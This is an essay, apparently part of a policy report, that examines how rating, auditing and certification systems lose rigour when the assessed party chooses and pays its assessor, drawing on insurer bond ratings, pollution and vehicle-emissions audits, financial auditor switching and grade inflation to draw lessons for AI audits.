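Suppose an insurer can buy $100 million of BBB bonds that are rated either publicly or privately. The regulator treats the two as equally risky and requires about $1.5 million of capital for either. But the privately rated bonds pay roughly $950,000 more interest a year, which compensates the insurer for taking extra risk.

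Drexler and Polacek studied bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025 and found an even larger gap. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable bonds with the same public rating, about the difference between A− and BBB−. They counted a bond as defaulted if it later fell into the NAIC's lowest class. By that measure, 0.43% of privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones.

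In their most revealing test, Drexler and Polacek checked whether a private rating helped to predict default once they knew a bond's yield. It hardly did, because buyers had demanded higher interest on the bonds that were more likely to fail, so the yield already reflected risk that the rating missed. Drexler and Polacek conclude that inflated private ratings are mainly a problem for regulators, because investors were not misled by them.

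Drexler and Polacek also found that part of the extra interest came from the bonds being hard to sell. Large sales pushed down the prices of privately rated bonds much more than those of publicly rated ones, and investors want compensation for that risk. Ratings cover only the risk of default, so treating an entire yield gap, including the 0.95-point one, as evidence of inflated ratings exaggerates the problem. Using defaults alone, Drexler and Polacek estimated that ratings were inflated by about one notch across all bonds and three notches among the safer-rated ones.

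Well-informed buyers did not protect rigorous ratings here, whereas Developer C, in the earlier example, kept paying for rigour as long as its customers could recognise it. Insurers could evidently recognise a weak rating, but they were also the companies the capital rule was supposed to restrain, and they wanted high interest with a low capital charge. The policyholders who would suffer if an insurer failed had no part in the choice. AI customers are usually separate from the developer seeking regulatory credit, so their scepticism is more likely to help. But a bank that earns money from a risky AI system, and needs a certificate only to satisfy its own regulator, would be more like the insurers.

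This is also good evidence that accepting weak and rigorous ratings equally can do harm even when nobody is deceived, as in Opp and colleagues' model of inflated ratings. It is harder to establish whether the agencies investigated less. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a July 2025 Senate inquiry into reports that Egan-Jones had about 20 analysts and had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments. That would be at least 150 investments per analyst, but the figures come from press reports and cover only one agency.

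### Evidence from losses and from the regulators' own grades

*Rating Without Market Discipline*, a 2026 paper by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, found that life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of their bond portfolios. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that these assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public grade. Losses were rare, at under 1%, but those were fairly good years for borrowers. The researchers concluded that private ratings were two to three notches too high, so a private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB.

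Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, note that the paper also found fewer downgrades among privately rated bonds. If more bonds are heading for losses, an agency that monitors them closely should downgrade more of them. Finding more losses but fewer downgrades suggests that some agencies were slow to notice trouble or to admit it.

The NAIC had already made a smaller comparison, using 109 securities that its own analysts had graded and that later received a private rating. The private rating was 2.74 notches higher on average, and Gschossmann and colleagues report that the gap was larger for smaller rating agencies. The NAIC published the comparison in June 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025 after the industry objected. The NAIC said the report needed "further editorial work", and as of June 2026 it had not published a new version.

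The sample was probably unrepresentative. An insurer that was happy with the NAIC's grade had little reason to pay for another, so the 109 securities may be mostly ones whose owners thought the first grade too low. Such a skew makes the comparison a poor guide to the average private rating, but it is what one would expect if insurers were shopping for better grades. The comparison also can't show which assessor was right, because the NAIC's analysts might have been too harsh. The Columbia and Chicago studies are more useful on that point because they cover what happened to the bonds afterwards.

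### The agencies' reply

Cox and colleagues at KBRA wrote the most detailed response to the Columbia paper. KBRA has an interest in the matter, since it discloses that borrowers, insurers and underwriters pay for its ratings, and it would probably lose business if regulators gave private ratings less weight. Even so, several of its objections are sound.

One objection concerns how the Columbia researchers measured losses. They counted impairments, which insurers record when they don't expect to recover the full cost of a bond. KBRA points out that an impairment is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. Ignoring the size of losses is a real weakness in any estimate of how much capital is missing. The point about accounting is less damaging. Insurers have some discretion over impairments, but they have no clear reason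 to be harsher on their privately rated bonds. If anything, delaying a write-down should be easier for a bond that rarely trades.

KBRA also objects that nobody observed a two-notch error. The Columbia researchers inferred it from losses, then applied it to every private rating to estimate that insurers need about $4 billion more capital. But their strongest evidence came from junk bonds, which KBRA says are only about 10% of privately rated holdings. This is probably KBRA's best argument. Drexler and Polacek, whose paper appeared three months later, partly answer it by finding that privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated ones. They found no such gap among junk bonds, which defaulted at a rate of 0.80% a year with private ratings and 0.87% with public ones. The two studies therefore agree that private ratings have been too generous overall but disagree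 about which ones. Drexler and Polacek had only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, so a few more bad years could change their results.

The Columbia data also don't identify which agency issued each rating. KBRA and Morningstar both complain about this, and it is a fair defence of any single agency, since a careful agency may be blamed for another's ratings. It isn't a defence of the capital rule, which doesn't distinguish between agencies either. Morningstar also called the paper's conclusions "severely flawed", while Egan-Jones declined to comment, according to The Royal Gazette. KBRA and Morningstar say they use the same standards for public and private ratings and have good records with both. The natural test of that would be a breakdown of losses by agency.

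The Columbia paper also compared analysts' education and time in the job, and suggested that the agencies most active in private ratings might have weaker staff. Cox and colleagues correctly reply that the paper never connects these traits to the accuracy of ratings, and that the big agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the 2008 crisis. They add that the paper's explanation, a lack of market discipline, relies heavily on a very small group of bonds with both kinds of rating.

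KBRA also argues that the problem is small even if the Columbia researchers are right. An extra $4 billion is about 0.5% of the industry's capital, and would lower its overall ratio of capital to requirements from 868% to 830%. This is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but an industry average is little help in judging whether the insurers that hold the most privately rated debt have enough capital. Gschossmann and colleagues found six insurers with more than half their bonds in such debt at the end of 2024.

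### The power to override a rating

In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a rule that lets regulators reject an agency's rating for capital purposes. Sources disagree about when it took effect. Private Debt Investor's *NAIC eyes new framework for regulatory credit ratings* and Drexler and Polacek both give 1 January 2026, while KBRA's *Private Credit*, from June 2026, reports that the January start had been delayed. The most direct evidence is the NAIC's draft *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026), which record that regulators were told the power "is operational". Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC cited the power in a September letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. The most likely explanation is that the rule formally began in January but the NAIC was not ready to use it until the summer.

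The procedure is slow and gives insurers many chances to object. According to Sonnichsen and colleagues, a regulator or an NAIC analyst first flags a rating that looks unreasonable. If a committee of NAIC analysts agrees, every insurer that owns the bond has 45 days to send information, which can be extended by another 45. The analysts then work out their own grade, and can ask for the agency's rating to be removed only if the two differ by at least three notches. A group of state regulators hears from both sides and votes. If it removes the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating if it has one. Otherwise the NAIC's grade applies.

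The three-notch threshold is high compared with the typical gap, which averaged 2.74 notches in the NAIC's withdrawn comparison and was two to three in the Columbia estimate. An agency consistently generous by two notches would never trigger an override, although it could lower its clients' capital requirements on nearly every bond. The override is better suited to catching an occasional outrageous rating, and the NAIC describes it that way, expecting "very limited use". An insurer could also protect itself from an override by getting ratings from two lenient agencies.

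If an agency's ratings were consistently generous, regulators would need a way to judge the agency itself. The NAIC's adviser, the accounting firm PwC, said there is no formal process for checking whether different agencies' ratings are equivalent, according to meeting materials (NAIC, 2026). PwC has helped draft one, which might allow the NAIC to stop accepting ratings from agencies with persistent problems. In August 2026 the regulators sent the draft back for revision.

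After hackers broke into the NAIC's network in June 2026, some agencies stopped sending it data, and it suspended new bond designations from 18 June, according to Recamara (2026), in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*. The data feeds had resumed by mid-August, but regulators gave insurers extra time to file their private ratings. The NAIC must publish an anonymous summary within 45 days of removing any rating. Its chief analyst is due to report on the year's removals at the spring 2027 meeting.

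## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor

An insurer that dislikes one agency's rating of a bond can often use another's. Most companies that need an audit have similar freedom, since they choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm the next year. The Illinois audit law, the White House accord and the European route through notified bodies all leave these choices to the developer.

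When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, there can be too many favourable verdicts for three reasons. The developer can collect several opinions and use the best one, which may be an honest auditor's mistake. It can also move to an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Or its existing auditor can soften the verdict for fear of losing the work. Softening is the hardest to see from outside, because the developer never changes auditor and only one report exists.

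### Trying again until an auditor says yes

Suppose each auditor wrongly passes an unsafe system 20% of the time, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. A developer with an unsafe system has a 20% chance of a pass if it can ask only one auditor. If it can ask three, it is refused a pass only when all three catch the fault, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Its chance of getting at least one pass is therefore about 49%, even though every auditor is honest.

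When a developer can try three auditors and show the public only a pass, an unsafe system goes without a pass only if all three auditors catch the fault. If each has an 80% chance of catching it, independently of the others, that happens 51% of the time. Assuming one system in ten is unsafe and auditors never raise false alarms, a pass from a single auditor lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the developer could try three auditors, a pass lowers it only to about 5%.

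| Auditors the developer may try | Chance of a pass if each misses 20% of faults, independently | If each misses 20%, and half of those are faults no auditor could find | If each misses 5%, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 29% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 23% |

Assuming that auditors err independently of one another is generous for AI, where they may use the same public tests and share the same blind spots. The third column of the table accounts for this overlap. It reduces what a developer gains by shopping for a favorable auditor, but it also makes a second opinion less useful to a developer that honestly wants one.

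Shopping is also much cheaper when the audits are weak. A developer with an unsafe system that tries up to three weak auditors and stops at the first pass buys 2.44 audits on average. At the invented price of $0.5 million used earlier for weak assurance, those audits cost about $1.2 million, far less than one rigorous audit at $4.5 million. Trying up to three rigorous auditors could cost as much as $13.5 million, for a 14% chance of getting a pass.

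If developers had to publish every audit result, readers could see when a pass came alongside two failures. But this would do little about an auditor who passes 60% of unsafe systems at the first attempt, because a developer that passes the first time has no failures to disclose. Nor would it help if all auditors became more lenient and their error rate rose from 20% to 40%. Finding that companies rarely collect several opinions therefore doesn't show that their auditors are reliable.

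### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on softening comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an audit system whose rules looked strict. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed an annual audit from a certified firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollutants. They needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

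Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and few people trusted the results. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At the prices factories paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

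The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
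- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges secretly repeated readings at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

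Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of factories within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the back-checks found only 19%. Honest measurement error would have scattered readings on both sides of the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, which suggests that some of them wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported a factory within the limit in about 29% of readings.

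The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly 5. Some of the suspicious clustering remained, with auditors placing 39% of factories just under the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules. This largely rules out that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. The firms knew how to take an accurate reading and did so more often when the factory could not sack them. The comparison is less certain when the researchers also subtract the back-check readings to allow for real differences in pollution. On that measure, auditors reported pollution 0.21 standard deviations higher under the new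 system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), but when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the estimate was 0.15 and not statistically significant.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

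The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Factories at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, while those less than 50% over the limit did so in under 10%. Factories seem to have cut pollution when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

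### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment provides strong evidence that the four changes together made reports more honest, but it doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. The 80% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a law that copied only one of them would achieve.

Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories and to the existing trend. This suggests the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

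The evidence on back-checks is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues treat it as tentative. Late in the study, auditors who had recently had a reading checked under the old system began to report more accurately under that system. The researchers think these auditors had realised that anyone might check them.

The researchers also give reasons to think the parts need each other. Without checks, an auditor can easily pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. If auditors are checked but factories still choose them, auditors have a reason to be lenient because leniency gets them hired. If auditors are assigned but paid too little, they can't afford to do the measuring. These arguments are plausible, and they suggest that changing who pays the auditor is not a complete solution.

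Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. The two-year trial may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

### Car inspections in New York

Vehicle emissions testing provides much larger samples, although without random assignment. In New York State, private garages decide if a car is clean enough to stay on the road. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can by passing more cars.

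*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for location and the cars' model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that roughly one in every hundred failing cars would pass instead. The first rival had about three times this effect.

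Stations might cluster in places where people take good care of their cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that only competition would explain. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Rivals also had almost no effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages.

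Competition apparently did less damage where the test was harder to cheat. A mechanic can hide a car's faults by erasing the stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which take some driving to become ready again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unready indicators and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 points and had practically no effect on the newer cars.

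Garages had a commercial reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage that lost a customer also lost repair work that could be worth far more than the test. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established garages did.

Standard & Poor's, by contrast, applied stricter standards than its rival when it began rating insurance companies. This may be because investors need accurate ratings to decide whether to trust an insurer, so a new agency gains by being believable, whereas a driver just needs a pass to renew a registration and gains nothing from a stricter test.

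The effect of competition is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed. Those studies covered an older tailpipe test that was easier to manipulate. Having fewer garages might therefore reduce leniency only a little, and drivers would have to travel further.

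### Companies that change financial auditors

In financial auditing, an unfavourable verdict is often a warning that the company may not survive. Such a warning can lower the share price and make borrowing harder, so managers have good reason to look for an auditor who won't issue one.

Early American research concluded that companies gained nothing by switching auditors, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favorable than the old auditors' last ones. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, made a better comparison, between the opinion a company would likely get if it switched and the one it would likely get if it didn't. Suppose a struggling company has an 80% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it switches. Most companies that switch in this position will still get a bad opinion, so comparing this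 year's report with last year's will show no benefit, even though switching cut their risk by a quarter.

Lennox used data on British companies that switched auditors and those that did not to estimate the opinion each would have received had it done the opposite. The prospect of a better opinion was a highly significant predictor of a switch. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. The rest had other causes, such as fees or a merger. The dismissals motivated by opinion shopping came later in the reporting period, perhaps because managers had waited to see what opinion the auditor was likely to give, or because a new auditor hired late has less time to find problems.

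These are estimates from a statistical model. Nobody observed the opinion a dismissed auditor would have given, and a company may have changed auditors for a reason the model left out. Garcia Osma and colleagues used the same method on Spanish companies in *Opinion-shopping* (2022) and also found successful shopping between audit firms. They found none between individual partners, although an earlier study in China had.

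A company can shop for a favorable audit opinion by switching auditors or by staying with one that is already lenient. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) counts both as shopping and describes research on distressed American companies, most of which had shopped. Compliance Week reports that the data covered more than 11,000 such companies between 2004 and 2012, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened the rules on auditor independence. The study linked shopping to lower audit quality and a greater likelihood of reporting failures, which makes it harder to argue that companies were only escaping overly harsh auditors.

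Switching auditors can make audits less accurate even if the new auditor is as strict as the old one. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox's earlier study of British companies from 1987 to 1994, found that a switch replaced an established auditor with one who knew less about the business. A rule that forced AI developers to change auditors every year could have the same drawback, since auditors need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is costly.

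Some companies change auditors for good reasons. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. They tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise, and the researchers concluded that the moves were more about improving information than hiding bad news. An AI developer might likewise leave a generalist for an auditor who understands biological risks. A regulator who treated every change as suspicious would discourage such changes.

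### What holds shopping back

Reputation gives some auditors a reason to resist their clients. Lennox (1999), in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, found that large audit firms' reports warned of financial distress more accurately than small firms' reports, after controlling for differences between their clients. A large firm has more business to lose if a bad report becomes public, and can more easily afford to lose the client who wanted it. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this incentive was evidently not enough to make the ordinary audit reliable.

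Disclosure makes switching auditors less attractive. An American company whose securities are registered with the SEC must promptly report a change of auditor, along with any disagreements with the outgoing auditor during the previous two years. At the time of Lennox's American study, professional rules also required the outgoing auditor to notify the SEC separately, so a company could not easily hide the change. Lennox cites evidence that share prices fell when these notices revealed a disagreement. Britain had no equivalent requirement to notify the London Stock Exchange. Lennox still found opinion shopping in the United States, so disclosure seems to limit the practice but not prevent it.

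Liability can influence the people who approve the auditor. American courts have held members of a board's audit committee to a higher standard of care than other outside directors, and Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. However, independent members were then more likely to leave. They may have resigned to protect their reputations, or managers may have pushed them out. Either way, the committee lost some of the people best placed to object next time. The White House accord relies on a similar board committee to make sure the company fixes problems.

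Regulators can check auditors more directly by inspecting them. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of testing stations in 2010. These audits and complaints from drivers led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, together about 1.5% of the stations in the study. Competition still affected pass rates over the period, so this level of inspection did not end leniency, though there might have been much more without it. American audit firms used to review each other's work. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) describes how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced those peer reviews with inspections by an independent board.

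Inspectors can also check the auditor's work itself, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. This is more demanding than checking the auditor's qualifications or paperwork, which Gujarat's old rules already covered.

### Breast implants and the European certifiers

European medical device law lets a manufacturer choose among notified bodies in different countries, and a certificate from any of them gives access to the whole EU market. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, used TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times to check its quality system and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants.

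In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. The company's founder admitted hiding the unapproved silicone from inspectors for its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which has maintained that PIP deceived it.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National courts could still hold a negligent notified body liable.

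None of this shows that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient, and a certifier that visited without warning might also have missed a determined fraud. But while unannounced visits were optional, a certifier that insisted on them made the same CE marking more trouble for its clients to get. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires every notified body to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, so a manufacturer can no longer avoid them by choosing a different one.

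### The dispute over Delve's security reports

Software companies face a similar choice when customers ask for proof of good security. They usually provide either a SOC 2 report, which gives an outside accounting firm's opinion on their security controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Start-ups now sell software that helps companies quickly gather the evidence and prepare for the audit.

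In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused one of these start-ups, Delve, of hosting web pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. The accusation appeared in *Delve*, a long post that linked to leaked reports. According to The American Bazaar, the post also accused the company of inventing evidence of board meetings and tests, and of "generating auditor conclusions on behalf of certification mills that rubber stamp reports".

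Delve disputed this. It said customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other compliance platforms also used. It also said it gave customers templates for documenting their processes, as its competitors did. "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'", the company said, according to AIChief. DeepDelver rejected the reply. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the allegations as unproven and discusses what would follow if they were accurate.

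The accusations aren't evidence of how often SOC 2 auditors give way to clients. But by Delve's own account, the company that helps a customer prepare for an audit can also introduce the auditor. An audit firm that gets many clients through one platform could lose more than a single fee by writing a critical report, because the platform might recommend it less often.

IANS also points out that if certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability and regulatory exposure. Those companies should therefore care about the quality of the audit. But if they see only the finished certificate, they may discover its flaws too late to choose a better one.

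### How far this carries to AI

Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few auditors who can examine them, whereas New York had more than 11,000 testing stations and millions of cars. A developer therefore has less opportunity to go from one auditor to another until it gets a pass. If only two firms are qualified and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, the system has at most a 36% chance of getting a pass, assuming each firm examines it only once. A developer that changed auditors would also attract far more attention than a driver who tried another garage.

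Publication rules may not cover informal trial assessments, however. The duty to publish in Illinois applies only to the required audit, so a developer could first ask several firms for trial assessments and then hire the most agreeable firm for the official audit.

Softening is likely to be the larger problem, because a single client can provide so much of an auditor's income. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other work, would get a sixth of its income from each. Most specialist firms would have fewer clients and depend even more on each one.

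An auditor has more reason to soften a report when the client supplies a larger share of its business. Suppose an honest but damaging report raises the chance that the client leaves by 50 percentage points, and public exposure of a softened report would destroy the auditor's business. If the client supplies a quarter of that business, an honest report costs the auditor an expected 12.5% of it, so softening pays unless the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. If the client supplies only a thousandth, the expected loss is 0.05%, and a 1% chance of exposure is enough to keep the auditor honest. These figures are invented, but reputation seems likely to restrain a large accounting firm more than a small AI specialist, though the large firm may know much less about AI.

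An AI developer can also pressure its auditor in a way that a factory in Gujarat could not. An evaluator may need early access to the developer's models for its research as well as its audits, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if someone else pays the fee. METR admitted that working relationships influenced some of its decisions, even though no company could veto its report. Central payment would not remove this dependence unless the auditor also had a right to access.

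More auditors would make developers less dependent on a few firms and increase audit capacity, but the car inspections suggest that competition could also make auditors more lenient. Rivals had the most effect where there had been none before, and new garages responded most to competition. The Trusted Professional's *Study* reports a similar link between competition among financial audit firms and opinion shopping by their clients. California's planned independent verification organizations would need enough supervision to stop new entrants from competing on leniency. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but add that recent American experience shows concentration alone is not enough.

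The back-check is probably the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Anyone with the right equipment could return to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutant. An inspector could do something similar for AI by rerunning an auditor's capability tests on a stored copy of the model, but it would be much harder to repeat the auditor's interviews or check a judgment that the company's internal controls were adequate. If auditors were paid for accuracy only on what inspectors could measure again, they might put more effort into the tests and less into the interviews.

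Honest reports also need consequences to change what developers do. The Gujarat factories that cleaned up were the ones facing closure or disconnection. The fines in Illinois are small for a frontier developer, and the accord imposes none, so a developer might respond less to an accurate, damaging audit than those factories did.

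## How grades and certificates lose their meaning

When some auditors soften their reports, honest reports lose value too, because customers trust every certificate with the same name a little less. Economists have studied how university grades and website trust seals lose value in this way, and both are much better documented than AI audits.

### When a credential is informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a degree could help employers identify able workers even if the course taught nothing useful. This works only if less able people find the degree so much harder to get that it isn't worthwhile for them.

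Suppose, with invented figures, that an able worker is worth $100,000 to an employer and a less able one $50,000, and that employers pay what they expect a worker to be worth. A degree costs an able worker $20,000 in fees, time and effort, and a less able one $60,000. If employers treat the degree as a sign of ability, an able worker who gets one ends up with $80,000 and a less able worker with $40,000. Either would get $50,000 without it, so only able workers get the degree, and employers can rely on it.

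Now a college offers an easy version of the degree under the same name. It costs able workers $5,000 and less able ones $15,000. Everyone takes it, because even able workers would get no extra pay for the hard version. Employers can't tell the graduates apart, so they pay them all the average, $75,000. Workers spend as much in total as before, but employers learn nothing from their degrees.

A weak form of AI assurance, such as a document review, is about as easy for a developer with a dangerous model as for a careful one, and both will usually pass. A deep investigation is harder for the developer with the dangerous model, who must fix the fault first or risk being refused a certificate. If both assessments lead to the same certificate, customers can no longer use it to tell the two developers apart.

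### Why a school inflates its grades

A single school can also make the same grade easier to earn in some years than in others. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005; journal version 2007) models employers who can see how many A's a school gives but not how many of its students are good. These employers can't tell whether a year with many A's had strong students or easy grading.

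Imagine a school with 100 students in each year. One year in four is strong, with 60 good students, and the other years have 30. Employers would pay $10,000 extra for a student they knew to be good. The school wants all its students to do well, but counts a good student's pay three times as heavily as a mediocre one's, perhaps because successful graduates donate more.

If employers expected the school to always grade honestly, they would pay the full $10,000 for an A even in a year with 60 of them. The school could then give 60 A's in an ordinary year, and 30 mediocre students would gain $10,000 each at no cost to the good ones. Employers expect this, so they discount A's from any year with 60. In the model's equilibrium, the school inflates its grades in a third of ordinary years. Half of the years with 60 A's are then strong ones, and an A from such a year is worth $7,500. Inflating brings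 30 mediocre students $7,500 each, or $225,000 in total. It costs 30 good students $2,500 each, but the school gives their losses triple weight, so the loss also counts as $225,000.

Employers value an A correctly on average, but the school still loses, because in strong years its good students earn $7,500 extra for an honest A instead of $10,000. The school would be better off if it could credibly promise to grade honestly, but employers can't check whether it has kept the promise.

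Grade inflation can also spread between schools. If good students tend to arrive at many schools in the same years, employers compare schools, and one school's A's look more believable when another is also giving many. When one school grades more easily, others therefore gain more from doing the same. But employers are also harder to fool when they have more schools to compare, so the model predicts less inflation with many schools than with one. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) reaches a similar result about contagion through a different mechanism, in which a school that inflates its grades ignores how this lowers the average quality of students with good grades.

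Chan and colleagues apply their argument to auditors, who may pass a risky company to keep it as a client, which makes their approval worth less to sound companies. They also predict less grade inflation in subjects like physics, where outsiders can easily spot a student whose grade is wrong, than in subjects like sociology, where this is harder. Inflated results are likewise easier to spot in an AI capability test that others can rerun than in a judgment that a company's internal controls are adequate.

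Grade inflation can leave employers better off, according to a model by Boleslavsky and Cotton described on the economics site VoxEU. In the model, the freedom to grade strategically encourages schools to invest in better teaching, which can outweigh the loss of information in grades. Studies also disagree about how much grades have risen. Average American college grades rose from about 2.4 (just above a C+) in 1960 to 3.0 (a B) in 2006, according to data cited in a study of Wellesley College. But *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013), which used national samples, found that grades at four-year colleges fell in the decades after 1972.

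### Cornell publishes its median grades

Chan and colleagues doubted that showing on transcripts how generously each course is graded would be enough to fix the problem, because employers in their model already know the share of A's and still can't tell a strong class from an easy grader.

Cornell University voted in April 1996 to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts, partly to encourage students to take courses with low medians. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) found that students moved towards leniently graded courses instead. An earlier version, *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005), used more than 800,000 course grades from 1990 to 2004.

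Before 1998, a course's previous median had no detectable effect on enrolment. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18% more students. Strong students were less drawn to higher medians, and the same rise cut the share of students with high admission test scores by 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 35%. The web page with the medians had about 103 visits a day while students were choosing the next semester's courses, compared with 48 at other times.

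The 18% figure applies to courses above introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. When Bar and Zussman added smaller courses and those offered every semester, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. A high median might also have attracted students because it reflected good teaching. Still, the 2009 article attributes "a significant share" of the acceleration in Cornell's grade inflation to students' new choices, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation Evidence from Two Policies* (2014).

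Cornell had carried out only half of its plan. It did not add median grades to transcripts until 2008, and it took them off its website in 2011, according to Masci's *Students Question Median Grades*. In December 2023 it voted to remove them from transcripts as well, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Student's Plea for Grade Transparency* (2024). From the end of 1997 until the study's data end in 2004, students could easily look up which courses were lenient, while an employer reading a transcript saw only the grade. The study is therefore a poor test of what happens when employers know about grading standards, but it does warn against informing only the students who want the grades. Similarly, a public record of AI auditors' pass rates would help developers find a lenient auditor unless customers read it too.

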